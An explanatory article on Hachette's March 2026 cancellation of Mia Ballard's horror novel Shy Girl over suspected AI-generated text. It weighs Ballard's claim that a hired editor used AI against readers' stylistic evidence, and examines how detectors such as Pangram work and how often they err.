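# Mia Ballard's denial and the consequences of Hachette's decision to drop Shy Girl

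## What was Shy Girl, and what did Hachette do?

*Shy Girl* is a horror novel that the American writer Mia Ballard self-published in February 2025. Later that year the publisher Hachette acquired it, brought out a British edition and scheduled an American one. Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one on 19 March 2026, a day after The New York Times approached the company with evidence that the text appeared to be AI-generated. Ballard denies using AI and says an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published version used it. No public finding has established who used it.

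Generative AI is software that produces new text or images on request. The kind that writes prose is usually a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. An AI detector is a program that estimates, from patterns in a text, whether a language model produced it. In *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year*, the publishing consultant Thad McIlroy (2026) reports that Pangram, a company that sells such a detector, labelled 78.4% of the British edition as AI text. That figure is a share of the document, not the probability that Ballard used AI.

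The main dates are these:

- February 2025: Ballard self-publishes *Shy Girl*.
- June 2025: The trade magazine The Bookseller carries news of the British acquisition.
- 30 July 2025: Hachette's American company announces that it will publish the book too.
- 6 November 2025: The British edition goes on sale.
- 18 March 2026: The New York Times approaches Hachette.
- 19 March 2026: Hachette cancels the American edition and discontinues the British one.
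- April 2026: The month in which Hachette had first planned to release the book in the United States.

### The novel and its early readers

Gia, a lonely woman in debt, meets a wealthy man called Nathan on a "sugar dating" site, where people exchange companionship for money. She agrees to live as his pet if he pays her debts. Nathan then holds her captive, and she becomes more like an animal the longer he keeps her.

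Publishers sold the book as "femgore", a label for bloody horror built around women's anger. In her statement for Hachette Book Group's *Acquisition Announcement*, Ballard called it "a visceral exploration" of themes including "bodily autonomy" and "feminine rage". According to her short public biography, she is a poet and fiction writer who lives in Northern California with her partner and dog. She had already written at least one novel, *Sugar*. McIlroy looked for a website or public contact address for her in February 2026 and found neither.

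A writer who self-publishes takes on the publisher's job, usually through an online service such as Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing. No publishing house edits the manuscript, so the author either goes without an editor or hires a freelance one, as Ballard says she did. Her self-published paperback was 237 pages long and cost $15. On NetGalley, a website that gives reviewers free digital copies of books, 404 members had rated that edition.

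The larger audience was on Goodreads, Amazon's site for rating and discussing books. The Independent, in *Horror novel reportedly pulled from publication after suspected use of AI*, put the count at about 4,900 ratings, with an average of 3.52 stars out of five. A further measure, on Goodreads' *Shy Girl* page, showed 34,915 people who had marked the book as one they wanted to read. (The same page has 1 March 2025 as the date of first publication, where news reports agree on February.)

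These numbers are a better measure of attention than of sales. Anyone with an account can rate a book, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that many of the early ratings came from people reading advance copies. The average is also hard to interpret. The Independent described the early reviews as strong, yet 3.52 is a middling score. The newspaper was writing in March 2026, after readers had been arguing about AI for months, and that argument may have affected some of the ratings.

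### How the book came to Hachette

Hachette is one of the "Big Five", the companies that dominate general-interest publishing in the United States. The others are Penguin Random House, HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Macmillan. Each company publishes under dozens of imprints, which are brands that generally have their own editors and their own kind of book. The name on a book's spine is the imprint's.

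Press reports linked *Shy Girl* to several imprints. Hachette is a French group with separate companies in Britain and America. In Britain the book belonged to Wildfire, an imprint of Headline, which is a division of Hachette UK. In America it belonged to Run For It, a horror imprint of Orbit, which is a division of Hachette Book Group. Hachette Book Group's *Orbit Announces New Horror Imprint, Run for It* (2024) set out the American structure when the imprint began. Reports that name either Orbit or Run For It are therefore right about the American edition.

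Orbit's British arm also has a horror list with the same name. Orbit's *RUN FOR IT* (2024) gave autumn 2025 as the date for the first British titles. *Shy Girl* reached British shops that same season, but it came from Wildfire, a different part of the company.

Wildfire acted first, and its commissioning editor, Areen Ali, told The Bookseller in June 2025 that it had been a pleasure to work with Ballard on "refining her brilliant novel". According to McIlroy, Hachette UK dealt with Ballard directly, without an agent. That is unusual at a publisher of this size. A literary agent negotiates the author's contract and afterwards passes messages and complaints between author and publisher.

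Orbit then announced on 30 July 2025 that it was "thrilled" with the acquisition. Its editor Angelica Chong had bought the North American rights from Rebecca Folland at Wildfire, so they passed from one Hachette company to another. This suggests that Ballard's contract was with the British company rather than Orbit.

McIlroy says the main reason for a publisher to acquire a self-published book is the online chatter around it and the sales that come with the chatter. Big houses increasingly search self-published work for likely hits, as The New York Times noted in its coverage of the case. *Shy Girl is a window to the future*, an essay in SHuSH, the newsletter of the Canadian publisher Sutherland House, criticizes publishers who buy on Amazon rankings and TikTok popularity for "outsourcing judgement". Hachette has not explained why it chose this novel, so the criticism is an inference from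 a general trend. The British marketing is consistent with it, since Wildfire's description for reviewers opened by calling the book the revenge novel "that EVERYONE is talking about".

### The British edition and the planned American one

Wildfire published the British edition of *Shy Girl* on 6 November 2025 at £14.99, according to NetGalley. The book had grown to 352 pages, with a bonus chapter and a short story called "Harold".

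Hachette had also worked on the existing text. The self-published edition was no longer on sale by early 2026, but McIlroy got a copy through an interlibrary loan in San Francisco and compared it with Wildfire's. He found that someone had clearly copy-edited the novel, so at least one person working for Hachette had gone through it line by line. This matters to the dispute because Ballard's explanation concerns the editing of the self-published version, but McIlroy sent Pangram Wildfire's text, with the bonus material removed.

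The British edition had sold about 1,800 print copies by the time of the cancellation, according to the book sales tracker NielsenIQ BookData. That is fewer than a hundred a week over the nineteen weeks it was on sale. The figure excludes ebooks, which were widely available from European retailers.

The American edition was the bigger prospect, and its release date changed at least once. In December 2025, Hachette Book Group's *Shy Girl* page gave a release date of 7 April 2026, with the paperback priced at $19.99 and the ebook at $9.99. A later Hachette listing changed the date to 21 April. In news reports of 20 March, The Washington Times gave the release month as May, and Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026) specified 19 May. The most likely explanation is that Hachette postponed the book again shortly before cancelling it, though the May date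 appears only in press reports.

Advance copies were already circulating, and Hachette had collected admiring quotations from other novelists, including Olivie Blake and Hannah Whitten. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly reviewed the American edition on 27 January 2026. Its review, *Shy Girl* (2026), called the novel a "lackluster sophomore outing" whose violence was hard to look away from but whose ideas lacked depth. The anonymous reviewer did not mention AI.

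### The announcement of 19 March 2026

Hachette made its decision public on a Thursday, the day after The New York Times contacted the company. Orbit would not publish the American edition, and Wildfire would stop producing and selling the British one. By that afternoon the novel had disappeared from Amazon and Hachette's website, according to the Times report that SHuSH quotes.

"Hachette remains committed to protecting original creative expression and storytelling," a company spokesperson told several news organisations. Hachette also told BBC News that Orbit "will not publish Shy Girl" and that Wildfire had decided "to no longer continue publishing their edition". This is the company's clearest confirmation of which imprint held which edition. *Horror novel cancelled amid AI concerns*, by the news agency BANG Premier, repeated these words.

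Hachette told the Times that it had cancelled the book after "a lengthy and thorough analysis", and that it "values human creativity and requires authors to attest that their work is original". It also said that it asks authors to disclose to it whether and how they used AI in making a book. The company disputed the impression that the newspaper had forced the cancellation. *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated*, Erin Somers's (2026) report for the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch, quoted the company as saying that Orbit "decided to cancel the book…prior to article". But the newspaper's approach came on 18 March and the article appeared on 19 March, so the statement would be true even if Orbit had decided overnight, after the approach.

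Hachette did not say in any of these quoted remarks that AI had written the novel, or how much of it, and it did not accuse Ballard of anything. Some of the coverage went further. The A.V. Club, in *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves after accusations of AI use*, reported that Hachette had concluded that AI generated large portions of the book, and the Publishers Lunch headline gave AI generation as the reason for the cancellation. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) referred more carefully to "strong suspicions of AI use", and Natalie Wall (2026), in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, wrote of "accusations". Only these last two descriptions are accurate. Many readers inferred AI use because Hachette dropped the novel while praising original expression, but the company did not publish a finding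 or the analysis behind its decision.

### Why people called it the first case of its kind

According to SHuSH, the New York Times suggested that *Shy Girl* was the first significant novel from a major publishing house to be cancelled over possible AI use. Those qualifications matter because AI-written books were not new in 2026. SHuSH described AI use in self-publishing as widespread and often open. A major publisher is supposed to be different, because its editors choose the books and it vouches for them by putting its name on the cover.

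Nobody can know whether *Shy Girl* was the first novel from a major publisher to contain AI text. Publishers cannot reliably tell which manuscripts contain such text, and an author who used AI without saying so may never have been noticed. The penalty was new, however, because a Big Five company had withdrawn a novel from sale in one country and cancelled it in another over suspicion about how its text was produced. McIlroy told the Times that the case was "proof positive" of something that many people in the trade had been expecting.

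It also meant that Hachette had no obvious precedent to follow. When Publishers Weekly asked the Big Five publishers how they were adapting to AI-assisted writing, only Penguin Random House replied.

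## What exactly does Ballard deny?

Ballard denies using AI herself, but she says that the person who edited the self-published version used it, or may have, so her denial does not cover all of the printed text. She has made two known public statements about this, a YouTube comment in January 2026 and an email to The New York Times in March. Most people know both statements through paraphrases, which differ from one another.

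### The YouTube comment

In January 2026 the YouTube channel frankie's shelf posted a nearly three-hour video arguing that *Shy Girl* was probably AI "slop". Ballard replied in the comments, but her reply has since disappeared, so readers now have to rely on other people's descriptions of it.

According to The A.V. Club, Ballard said that she wrote the book entirely by herself and that an associate then did a large amount of editing and formatting. *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*, in the newsletter countercraft, calls this person a friend who "changed a lot of the wording" and adds that Ballard said she had no time for a final check of the changes. *A Major Book Release Was Scrapped Due to AI Accusations*, in the newsletter litlaughluv, reports her saying that she could not guarantee an editor had not used AI. According to Bini's *Typing or prompting?*, in a student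 newspaper, she suggested that a friend might have used ChatGPT to review the draft without telling her.

These versions are compatible, since a friend can also be a paid editor. In self-publishing, formatting means turning a manuscript into the finished print or ebook file, so someone who both edited and formatted the book might well have been the last person to handle the text before it went on sale. That would explain how changes could reach readers without Ballard seeing them, though she is not reported to have said so.

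Ballard does not state as a fact in any of the four versions that the editor used AI. Still, countercraft wrote that she had "basically confessed", which overstates her comment. She said that somebody else had reworded her book and, according to the other accounts, denied in the same comment that she had used AI.

Bini also says that Ballard first denied any AI use and mentioned the friend only later. A change of story would give critics a reason to doubt her, but it would also be natural for an author who had only just started to wonder about her editor. Ballard may have made that first denial, but the evidence is weak, because the article neither quotes nor dates it and differs from other reports on other points. For example, Bini writes that Ballard is taking legal action against Hachette, while other outlets report that she is pursuing the editor.

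### The email to The New York Times

Ballard wrote to The New York Times on the evening of 19 March, after the cancellation. In the one sentence that news outlets quoted at length, she said the controversy had changed her life, her mental health was "at an all time low" and her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do".

The rest of her denial is reported in paraphrase. According to The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*, Ballard contended that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used AI. She would not explain how, because she was pursuing legal action. The Washington Times adds that the acquaintance did this without her knowledge.

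This claim is stronger than the one Ballard made in January, when she said only that an editor might have used AI. However, she may not have put the new claim so strongly herself. The words "had used A.I." come from the newspaper's summary of her email, and CBC News gave a weaker summary. The Blog Herald's *Hachette pulled a horror novel from release* (2026) quotes CBC as reporting that Ballard said it was "possible" an editor "might have". CBC may have been drawing on the January comment, or simply being careful. Ballard's own sentence fits the stronger version better, since "something I didn't even personally do" suggests she thinks someone else did it.

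If Ballard asserts that the editor used AI, she accepts that AI text probably got into the book, so she can hardly also argue that the AI detectors were wrong about all of it. If she only raises the possibility, she can still argue either that the editor used AI or that nobody did and the detectors mislabelled human writing as AI text.

### What she has said since

The Drey Dossier, a newsletter that has defended Ballard, is the only outlet known to have been in touch with her after March, and it reports speaking to her several times. The only new claim it attributes to her is that The New York Times first contacted her on 19 March, the day the story ran. If so, she had less than a day to write her email, which may partly explain why it contains so little detail.

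The newsletter provides no further details about the editor and no documents. Its writer claims not to care whether Ballard used AI and focuses on how other people treated her. Sympathetic conversations like this do little to test Ballard's story.

Ballard has also rejected claims that she used AI in her first novel, *Sugar*, and in a novella, *We All Rot Eventually*, according to The Post's *‘Shy Girl’ controversy indicative of the future of AI in publishing* (2026). The Post, a student paper in Ohio, does not quote her. These denials are separate from her explanation about the editor, which covers only *Shy Girl*.

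As of early December 2026, no interview or statement from Ballard about the editing is known after her remarks in March. The Blog Herald still relied on those remarks when it returned to the case in July 2026. The podcast episode *Mia Ballard's novel Shy Girl was cancelled for using AI*, from There Are No Girls on the Internet, says she has deleted most of her social accounts and "gone dark".

### The separate claims

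The denial contains four claims, and any of them could be true or false without settling the rest.

| Claim | January comment | March email |
|---|---|---|
| She wrote the book | Yes | Not in the reported wording |
| She did not personally use AI | Yes | Yes |
| The person who edited it used AI | Only as a possibility | Yes in most reports, a possibility in CBC's |
| She did not know | Yes | Yes |

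If an editor reworded much of the novel, the claim that Ballard wrote the book can only mean that she wrote the manuscript the editor received, not every sentence that went on sale.

Ballard's claim that she didn't know is the hardest of the four to check. An author could write a whole draft without using a chatbot and still agree to let an editor run it through one. The first three claims would then be true and the fourth false, but the published text would be the same as if she hadn't known. An outsider could find out whether she knew only from the people involved or their messages to each other.

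The labels for the editor matter for a similar reason. Futurism's *Plot Twist* describes an editor whom Ballard hired, The New York Times described an acquaintance, and other writers describe a friend or a freelance editor. These could all be the same person, but hiring an editor would normally leave a record such as an invoice or a payment, and perhaps a written agreement, whereas a friend's favour might leave only messages. "Hired" is therefore the easiest word to check in the March version, but it does not appear in the descriptions of the January comment.

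### What the denial concedes and leaves out

Ballard denies that she put AI text in the novel, according to The Blog Herald's reconstruction of her defence, but she allows that the published version may contain some. An AI score therefore cannot refute her, however high it is, because a detector examines only the words and cannot show who supplied them.

An editor could have put AI wording throughout the novel, while leaving the story entirely the author's, by pasting each chapter into a chatbot and asking for better prose. A light correction of spelling and grammar would not have that effect. If the AI text is as extensive as Pangram's figure of 78.4% suggests, Ballard's explanation only works if the editor rewrote the book heavily. "Changed a lot of the wording" is consistent with a heavy rewrite, but Ballard has not said how much changed.

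In *Dog Eat Dog*, the novelist who writes the newsletter chandlerks describes reading the self-published edition and thinking that a language model had written most of the prose, while Ballard had probably devised the plot and characters. The novelist admits that there is no proof of this and that Ballard may not have used AI at all. Even if the impression were right, it would not count against her explanation, because an editor who rewrote the whole book with AI would produce the same mixture.

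The larger difficulty is that having no time for a final check could explain the February 2025 edition, but not the one Wildfire published nine months later. Publishers normally send an author the copy-edited text and then the proofs (the typeset pages) for approval. If Wildfire did so, Ballard had at least one more chance to notice that much of the wording was not hers. Perhaps she skimmed the pages, or saw the changes and thought the editor had written them. In either case, she could still have been unaware of any AI use. She has not said whether she reread the book. countercraft is unsympathetic and tells authors that they are responsible for the edits they accept. That is fair, but it does not show who used AI.

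Ballard has not explained how she found out, either. In January she thought an editor might have used AI, and by March, according to most reports, she was sure. An admission from the editor in between would strongly support her account. If she worked it out from the video and the online discussion, she had no better evidence than her critics did.

SHuSH could not say whether Hachette asked Ballard about AI before she signed, or what she answered. If she did not know about an editor's AI use, she could truthfully have said that she knew of none. The claim in countercraft that the author "lied about it" assumes she knew, which she denies. From January, however, she knew that AI use was possible, and Hachette was still preparing the American edition. Neither side has said whether she raised it with the company in the weeks before the cancellation.

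chandlerks calls the explanation "the weakest defense imaginable", because Ballard neither stands behind her prose nor presents AI as a tool she valued. As public relations that may be right. But if an editor really did do this, Ballard has no stronger defence that is also true.

### Records that could test her account

A provenance record consists of the dated drafts, edit histories, notes and messages that show how a manuscript was written. Ballard's would be far more informative than anything in the finished book. The three main possibilities are that the editor introduced AI text, that the manuscript already contained AI text when the editor received it, and that nobody used AI and the passages flagged by readers and detectors are human writing.

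| Record | Editor introduced AI text | AI text was there before the edit | Nobody used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript from before the edit | Disputed passages missing or worded differently | Disputed passages present | Disputed passages present, unless the editor wrote them |
| Edit history of that manuscript | Gradual typing and revision | Possibly large blocks of finished text arriving at once | Gradual typing and revision |
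| File the editor sent back | Heavy rewriting, with the disputed passages appearing for the first time | Disputed passages largely unchanged | Ordinary human edits, light or heavy |
| Messages with the editor | Arrangements for the edit, then probably a complaint once the accusations began | No sign that the editor supplied the passages | Ordinary discussion of the edit |
| Payment records | A payment before February 2025, if the editor was paid | Possibly the same payment | Possibly the same payment |

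The manuscript from before the edit is the obvious thing to check first. If the disputed passages are missing from it, somebody added them later, and the file the editor returned should show whether the editor did. If the passages are already there, the explanation about the editor fails for them, but that would not prove that AI wrote them. The edit history would then matter more, although a block of text can appear in it all at once because the writer drafted it in another program.

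The dates have to be reliable too. Anyone can change a file's date on a laptop, but an old email attachment or an online service's version history is harder to fake.

Payment records would prove the least. They could confirm that Ballard hired someone and when, but not whether that person used a chatbot. The most direct evidence would be the editor's chatbot history, which Ballard presumably cannot get without the editor's cooperation or a court order. None of the files would show what Ballard knew. For that, an investigator would need the messages, which would not include anything said by phone.

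None of these records is known to be public as of early December 2026. That is little reason to doubt Ballard's account, because she said in March that legal action prevented her from going into detail, and a lawyer could reasonably tell her to keep private any documents that would be central to a claim against an editor. But her account of the edit remains untested until someone independent examines the records.

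Some readers have proposed comparing Hachette's edition with the self-published one, but this cannot test the editor explanation, because Ballard says the AI use happened before the self-published edition came out. If she is right and Hachette changed little, both editions should contain the same AI text. One commenter under litlaughluv's article nonetheless argued that the explanation "collapses" unless the two editions differ greatly. chandlerks bought both and, after a quick comparison that did not cover every page, found little or no change apart from the bonus material. McIlroy's comparison found copy-editing, which a quick look can easily miss. A more useful test would compare the self-published book with the manuscript before it, but nobody outside the dispute is known to have that manuscript.

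### The painting on the first cover

Critics also bring up an earlier episode that Ballard does not contest. The dog on her self-published cover came from *Dreamer*, a painting by Whyn Lewis. The Post reports that Ballard admitted taking the image from Pinterest without the artist's consent. countercraft also mentions the admission, but neither source says where she made it.

litlaughluv has the longest account. Lewis asked Ballard to remove the book from all retail sites, at around the time that news of the Hachette deal came out, and many readers withdrew their support. The newsletter also reproduces an anonymous forum post from someone who describes self-publishing *Shy Girl* with the picture. The poster says that the image had already been altered when they found it, that they could not trace the artist, and that they had not searched hard because they expected only a few people to read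 the book. litlaughluv warns that there is no definitive proof that Ballard wrote this, so it cannot count as her statement. Hachette's editions carried new artwork, which the newsletter considers heavily inspired by Lewis's painting.

The cover comes up in arguments about AI because both disputes concern the use of other people's creative work and whether an author was open about where hers came from. chandlerks uses the cover mainly to criticise Hachette, arguing that a publisher worried about AI should have checked a book with a stolen cover and sloppy formatting. That is a reasonable point about the publisher's caution. But the cover is no evidence that AI wrote the prose, because plenty of people who would take a picture from Pinterest write their own sentences.

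It does suggest that Ballard was careless in putting the first edition together, but carelessness fits her account at least as well as her critics'. If she published a cover without tracing the artist, she might also have published an edited manuscript without rereading it.

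## What evidence is there that AI wrote the text, and does it show who used it?

Readers' analysis of the style of *Shy Girl* and the results of AI detectors suggest that a language model wrote much of the published text. Together they make a fairly strong but not conclusive case, and neither shows who used the model.

### The case from style

The publishing analyst Jane Friedman reminds writers who worry that the evidence was thin that the first accusations came from people who had read the book. On 24 July 2025, six days before Hachette announced the American edition, a Goodreads reviewer was "pretty sure" that AI had generated the book. Earlier reviewers had complained about typos, broken formatting and repeated phrases without mentioning AI.

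A Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor was more specific, complaining that almost every noun had an adjective in front of it, many actions came with similes, descriptions came in threes and certain words kept recurring, according to Wall, who dates the post to mid-2025. On 22 January 2026 a Goodreads reviewer, also a self-described editor, made the points about adjectives and similes in almost the same terms. Wikipedia's article *Mia Ballard* also dates a Reddit accusation to that month. The same person may have written all of this, so it may be only one editor's opinion.

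The most thorough analysis is the frankie's shelf video of 19 January 2026, which goes through the novel's repeated phrases and odd similes at length. McIlroy found it convincing and says it had more than a million views before The New York Times published its story.

An enthusiastic early reviewer on Goodreads quoted a typical line from the novel, "a calm so thin it feels like the edge of a blade". Critics see the same kind of sentence as a sign of AI writing. They also point to the word "sharp", which appears 159 times in the 237 pages of the self-published paperback, or about twice every three pages, according to *A Light at the End of the Slop Tunnel, Part I* (2026), an article in the student newspaper The Carolinian. The total depends on whether words like "sharply" are included, and it could be different in Hachette's longer edition.

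A bigger problem with the count is that nobody appears to have published the same figure for Ballard's other books, or for horror novels that came out before ChatGPT. Without a comparison, the count shows only that the prose is repetitive. The other features have the same weakness, because chatbots learned their similes and groups of three from human writers. A feature is evidence of AI only to the extent that it is more common in AI text than in human text of the same kind. Even the Goodreads editor, who was "quite certain" that ChatGPT wrote the book, acknowledged that the book might only resemble AI writing and need a ruthless edit.

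A reviewer whose praise appears on the cover says that he never suspected AI when he read the self-published edition, though he adds that he has no experience of AI writing. In January 2026, another reviewer who had heard the accusation rejected it, saying that she never found the book repetitive. chandlerks, the novelist who thinks a language model wrote most of the prose, did not much notice the patterns from the video either, but was struck by how much of the text could be cut without loss. In one scene, a long passage that adds nothing new separates a question from its answer. chandlerks admits that this impression might never have formed, and certainly not with confidence, without the public argument about the book.

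### Can people recognise AI fiction?

Most people cannot tell AI-written fiction from human-written fiction, at least from short excerpts. In *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) took excerpts of about 100 words from twelve detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite each one with the same key details. They then showed each of 119 people five pairs of an original and its rewrite, and gave them 90 seconds per pair to pick out the AI version. The participants got 297 of 595 answers right (49.9%), about what they would have scored by guessing.

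Other experiments have had similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of AI accusations in Amazon reviews, cites six experiments with 4,600 participants, in which people identified AI-written self-descriptions 50–52% of the time, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a less formal test with eight stories of about 350 words. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers could not reliably tell which stories were AI-written, and preferred those that were.

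*Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites research on an important exception, people who used language models for writing every day. They identified AI non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the wording that gave it away. Some of the readers who said *Shy Girl* was AI-generated may have that skill, but nobody has tested them, and their confidence doesn't show that they have it.

These experiments are a good reason to distrust snap judgements, but they are less relevant to the video. Most participants in Suvanto and colleagues' test were not native English speakers, and they saw only four to seven lines at a time. Someone who spends days with a whole novel can notice habits that recur throughout it, which a short excerpt could not show.

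The same paper complicates the argument that repetition is evidence of AI. GPT-4.1's rewrites used a wider vocabulary than the originals, by about 22% on the researchers' estimate, because the model kept replacing plain words with synonyms. It often used "remarked" or "responded" where Christie or Sayers wrote "said". Heavy repetition of one word is therefore not a general mark of AI text. It could still be a mark of a particular chatbot that reuses the same words in chapter after chapter, which a study of separate short excerpts would not detect.

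### What the detectors reported

The best-known results come from Pangram, a detection company that Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded in 2023. Columbia Journalism Review describes Pangram's detector as popular with writers, journalists and academics. The company's staff helped bring the story to the press, so it was not an impartial tester.

| Who ran the test | What they tested | Reported result |
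|---|---|---|
| Spero, who posted it on 23 January 2026 | A file with a piracy site's address in it | 78% AI text |
| Pangram, for McIlroy | An ebook, probably Wildfire's edition | 78.4% AI text |
| McIlroy, with Originality and GPTZero | Presumably the same ebook | Agreement with Pangram, no percentages given |
| The New York Times, with several tools | Passages from the novel | Patterns typical of AI text |

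The patterns the Times listed were gaps in logic, too many melodramatic adjectives and overuse of groups of three. Detectors do not normally report gaps in logic, so journalists presumably found some of these patterns by reading the passages. The Reddit user had already listed the adjectives and the groups of three.

Spero told the newspaper he was very confident that the book was largely AI-generated "or very heavily A.I. assisted". The second description would include a novel that a person wrote in full and somebody then reworked with a chatbot.

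### How a detector arrives at a percentage

Suvanto and colleagues also built detectors, and their method shows how such a program learns:

1. They collected 8,068 human-written excerpts.
2. They had GPT-4.1 produce a matching version of each, so that the two sets differed in wording and not in subject.
3. They gave a program 70% of the excerpts, labelled as human or AI. The program adjusted its settings until its answers matched the labels as closely as possible.
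4. They used another 15% to decide when to stop the training.
5. They tested the finished program on the remaining 15%, which it had not seen before.

The five programs compared were right between 93% and 98% of the time on the same kind of excerpts that the human participants could not reliably classify.

The best of them was also the simplest. It gives every word a weight, positive if the word is more typical of AI text and negative if it is more typical of human text, and adds the weights up. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) sets out the sum as

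s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … ,

where each f is the value for a word or phrase (how often it occurs, for instance), each w is its weight and α is a fixed starting value. If s is zero or more, the program labels the text as AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 0, "remarked" has a weight of +0.4 and "said" has a weight of −0.3. A passage with one "remarked" and three uses of "said" scores 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so the program labels it human. A passage with three uses of "remarked" and one "said" scores 1.2 − 0.3 = +0.9, so the program labels it AI. A real program adds up thousands of weights, so no single word determines the label.

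Commercial detectors such as Pangram generally use neural networks, which have no readable list of weights. Suvanto and colleagues consider this a serious drawback because users who cannot see why a detector gave a result may trust it when it is wrong and accuse someone unjustly.

For a long document, a detector typically splits the text into passages, labels each one and reports the share labelled as AI. A result of 78.4% would then mean that the detector labelled that share of the novel's text as AI, not that a chatbot invented that share of the story. In Suvanto and colleagues' experiment, the events and details in all the AI excerpts came from Christie or Sayers, but GPT-4.1 generated the wording, so the detectors were right to label the excerpts as AI.

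The result can also depend on how much text the detector analyses at once. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) says a reader accused him of using AI in an essay he had written himself. Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words as 100% AI, but when he entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, the result was 100% human. Pangram gave both results with high confidence. The length of the sample counts against *Shy Girl*, because Pangram analysed the complete novel rather than one suspicious page. But deBoer's experience is a reason not to treat 78.4% as an exact measurement.

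### Which copy did Pangram scan?

Ideally, the testers would have bought both editions and scanned each one separately. Neither of the Pangram results came about in that way.

The Drey Dossier noticed that the preview of Spero's January post showed the address of OceanofPDF, a site that distributes pirated books. A pirated copy may match the published novel, but nobody has vouched for this file, and the address does not indicate which edition it contained.

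Shops refused to sell McIlroy the British ebook in America, so he asked a friend in Austria for a file without copy protection, and the friend emailed him one. In his essay he calls it Hachette's edition and says he removed the bonus section and short story before sending it to Pangram. He later told The Drey Dossier that he was not sure whether the file was Hachette's edition or the self-published one, or which retailer it came from. If he did remove that bonus material, the file was Hachette's edition, because the self-published book had none.

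This uncertainty affects how much the second scan adds to the first. If both files came from Wildfire's ebook, Pangram analysed nearly the same text twice, and the matching percentages show only that its software is consistent. If Spero's file was the self-published edition, the match would suggest that Hachette's copy-editing barely changed whatever Pangram was detecting.

If Ballard's account of the editor is true, the AI text was in the book by February 2025. A scan of the Wildfire edition alone also cannot show this. The early complaints are better evidence on this point than the detector results. Readers who noticed the style in July 2025 had the self-published version, so the features they objected to were in the book before Wildfire published it.

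Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the scanned file with printed copies of the two editions. Making one would be tedious but not difficult.

### How often are detectors wrong?

A detector can label human writing as AI text (a false positive) or miss AI text (a false negative). The false-positive rate matters most for an accused author.

The most useful independent test is by two economists, Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. It covers all three of the detectors that McIlroy used, and fiction made up about half of the material. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 1,000 excerpts from novels with an average length of 967 words. Four language models then wrote a counterpart to each. On the human novel excerpts the false-positive rates were:

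- Pangram: 0%
- Originality: 0.25%
- GPTZero: 0.45%
- RoBERTa, an older open-source detector: 53%

Pangram did not miss any of the AI novel excerpts either. These results are impressive, and McIlroy is right that detectors have improved a great deal since they got their bad reputation. The choice of detector also matters, as RoBERTa's score shows.

The error rate for a book like *Shy Girl* could be higher for several reasons. The human excerpts came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, whose prose is easier to tell from a chatbot's than that of a 2025 horror novel. Jabarian and Imas also set each detector's threshold, the score at which it labels a passage as AI, to suit the same passages they were testing. Finally, zero errors in 1,000 excerpts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Pangram claims a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000, according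 to *What the AI inquisition means for writers* (Hogan, 2026), but this sample is too small to confirm that.

Newer tests give similar results, with similar limits. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 10,000 human short stories with AI stories on the same premises. The best detectors trained on these stories scored above 99% at telling the two apart, but Binoculars, which was not trained on them, scored only 56%. The paper also cites research in which the detection rate for creative writing fell from 97% to 3% after a language model had learned to imitate human style. That finding concerns AI text that detectors miss, so it does not help an author whose book a detector has flagged.

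*Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports a test of whether Pangram is biased against African writers. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the Pan African Review published before 2024. If the writers' natural style had caused the flags on later articles, some of the older ones should have been flagged too. Whitcomb acknowledges the objection that Pangram may have been trained on those same older articles as examples of human writing.

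In *Pangram is not an oracle*, a post in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Emily (2026) raises the same concern about Pangram's own figures. Pangram reported no false positives in 25,996 student essays. She says a perfect score in language research usually points to a fault in the test, such as test material that was also in the training data. She also objects that Pangram reports only false positives in some case studies and only false negatives in others. A program that labeled every text human would produce no false positives, but it would also miss all AI-written text.

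Individual writers have also reported false positives. The Irish Times' *After the Shy Girl controversy* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, describes Antonio Bricio, an engineering consultant who had written his first novel. Originality reported with 100% confidence that he had used AI in a chapter. After he deleted some sentences, it reported with 100% confidence that a human had written the chapter. Another checker, Ace, gave the thriller writer Andrea Bartz's own work an AI score of 82%, then offered to "humanise" the text for her. Both cases depend on the writers' word. Bricio's is more relevant because McIlroy used Originality but not Ace.

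Some authors fear that detectors flag their writing because AI companies trained models on their books. Friedman calls this a misunderstanding. Hardly any living author has written enough to shape a model's general style, and a detector that flags *Frankenstein* as AI-written works poorly.

Jabarian and Imas measured how often a detector is wrong about a single excerpt, but *Shy Girl* is a 237-page novel containing dozens of excerpts that long. Random errors could not plausibly add up to 78% of them. If the result is a false positive, something about the prose must have caused the same error repeatedly. Ballard's writing habits could have done so, because an author's habits run through a whole book. Running Pangram on samples of her writing from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would test this. If it flagged those as well, its result for *Shy Girl* would lose most of its value as evidence.

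### How likely is it that a flag is right?

Even a good false-positive rate does not directly answer this. The answer also depends on how common AI novels are in the first place.

Suppose that 5% of novels are mostly AI text and that a detector catches 95% of them. Out of 20,000 novels, 1,000 would be mostly AI text, and the detector would flag 950 of those. If it also wrongly flagged 0.5% of the 19,000 human novels, that would add 95 false flags, so about 91% of its 1,045 flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the human novels, that would add 950 false flags, and only half of its flags would be right.

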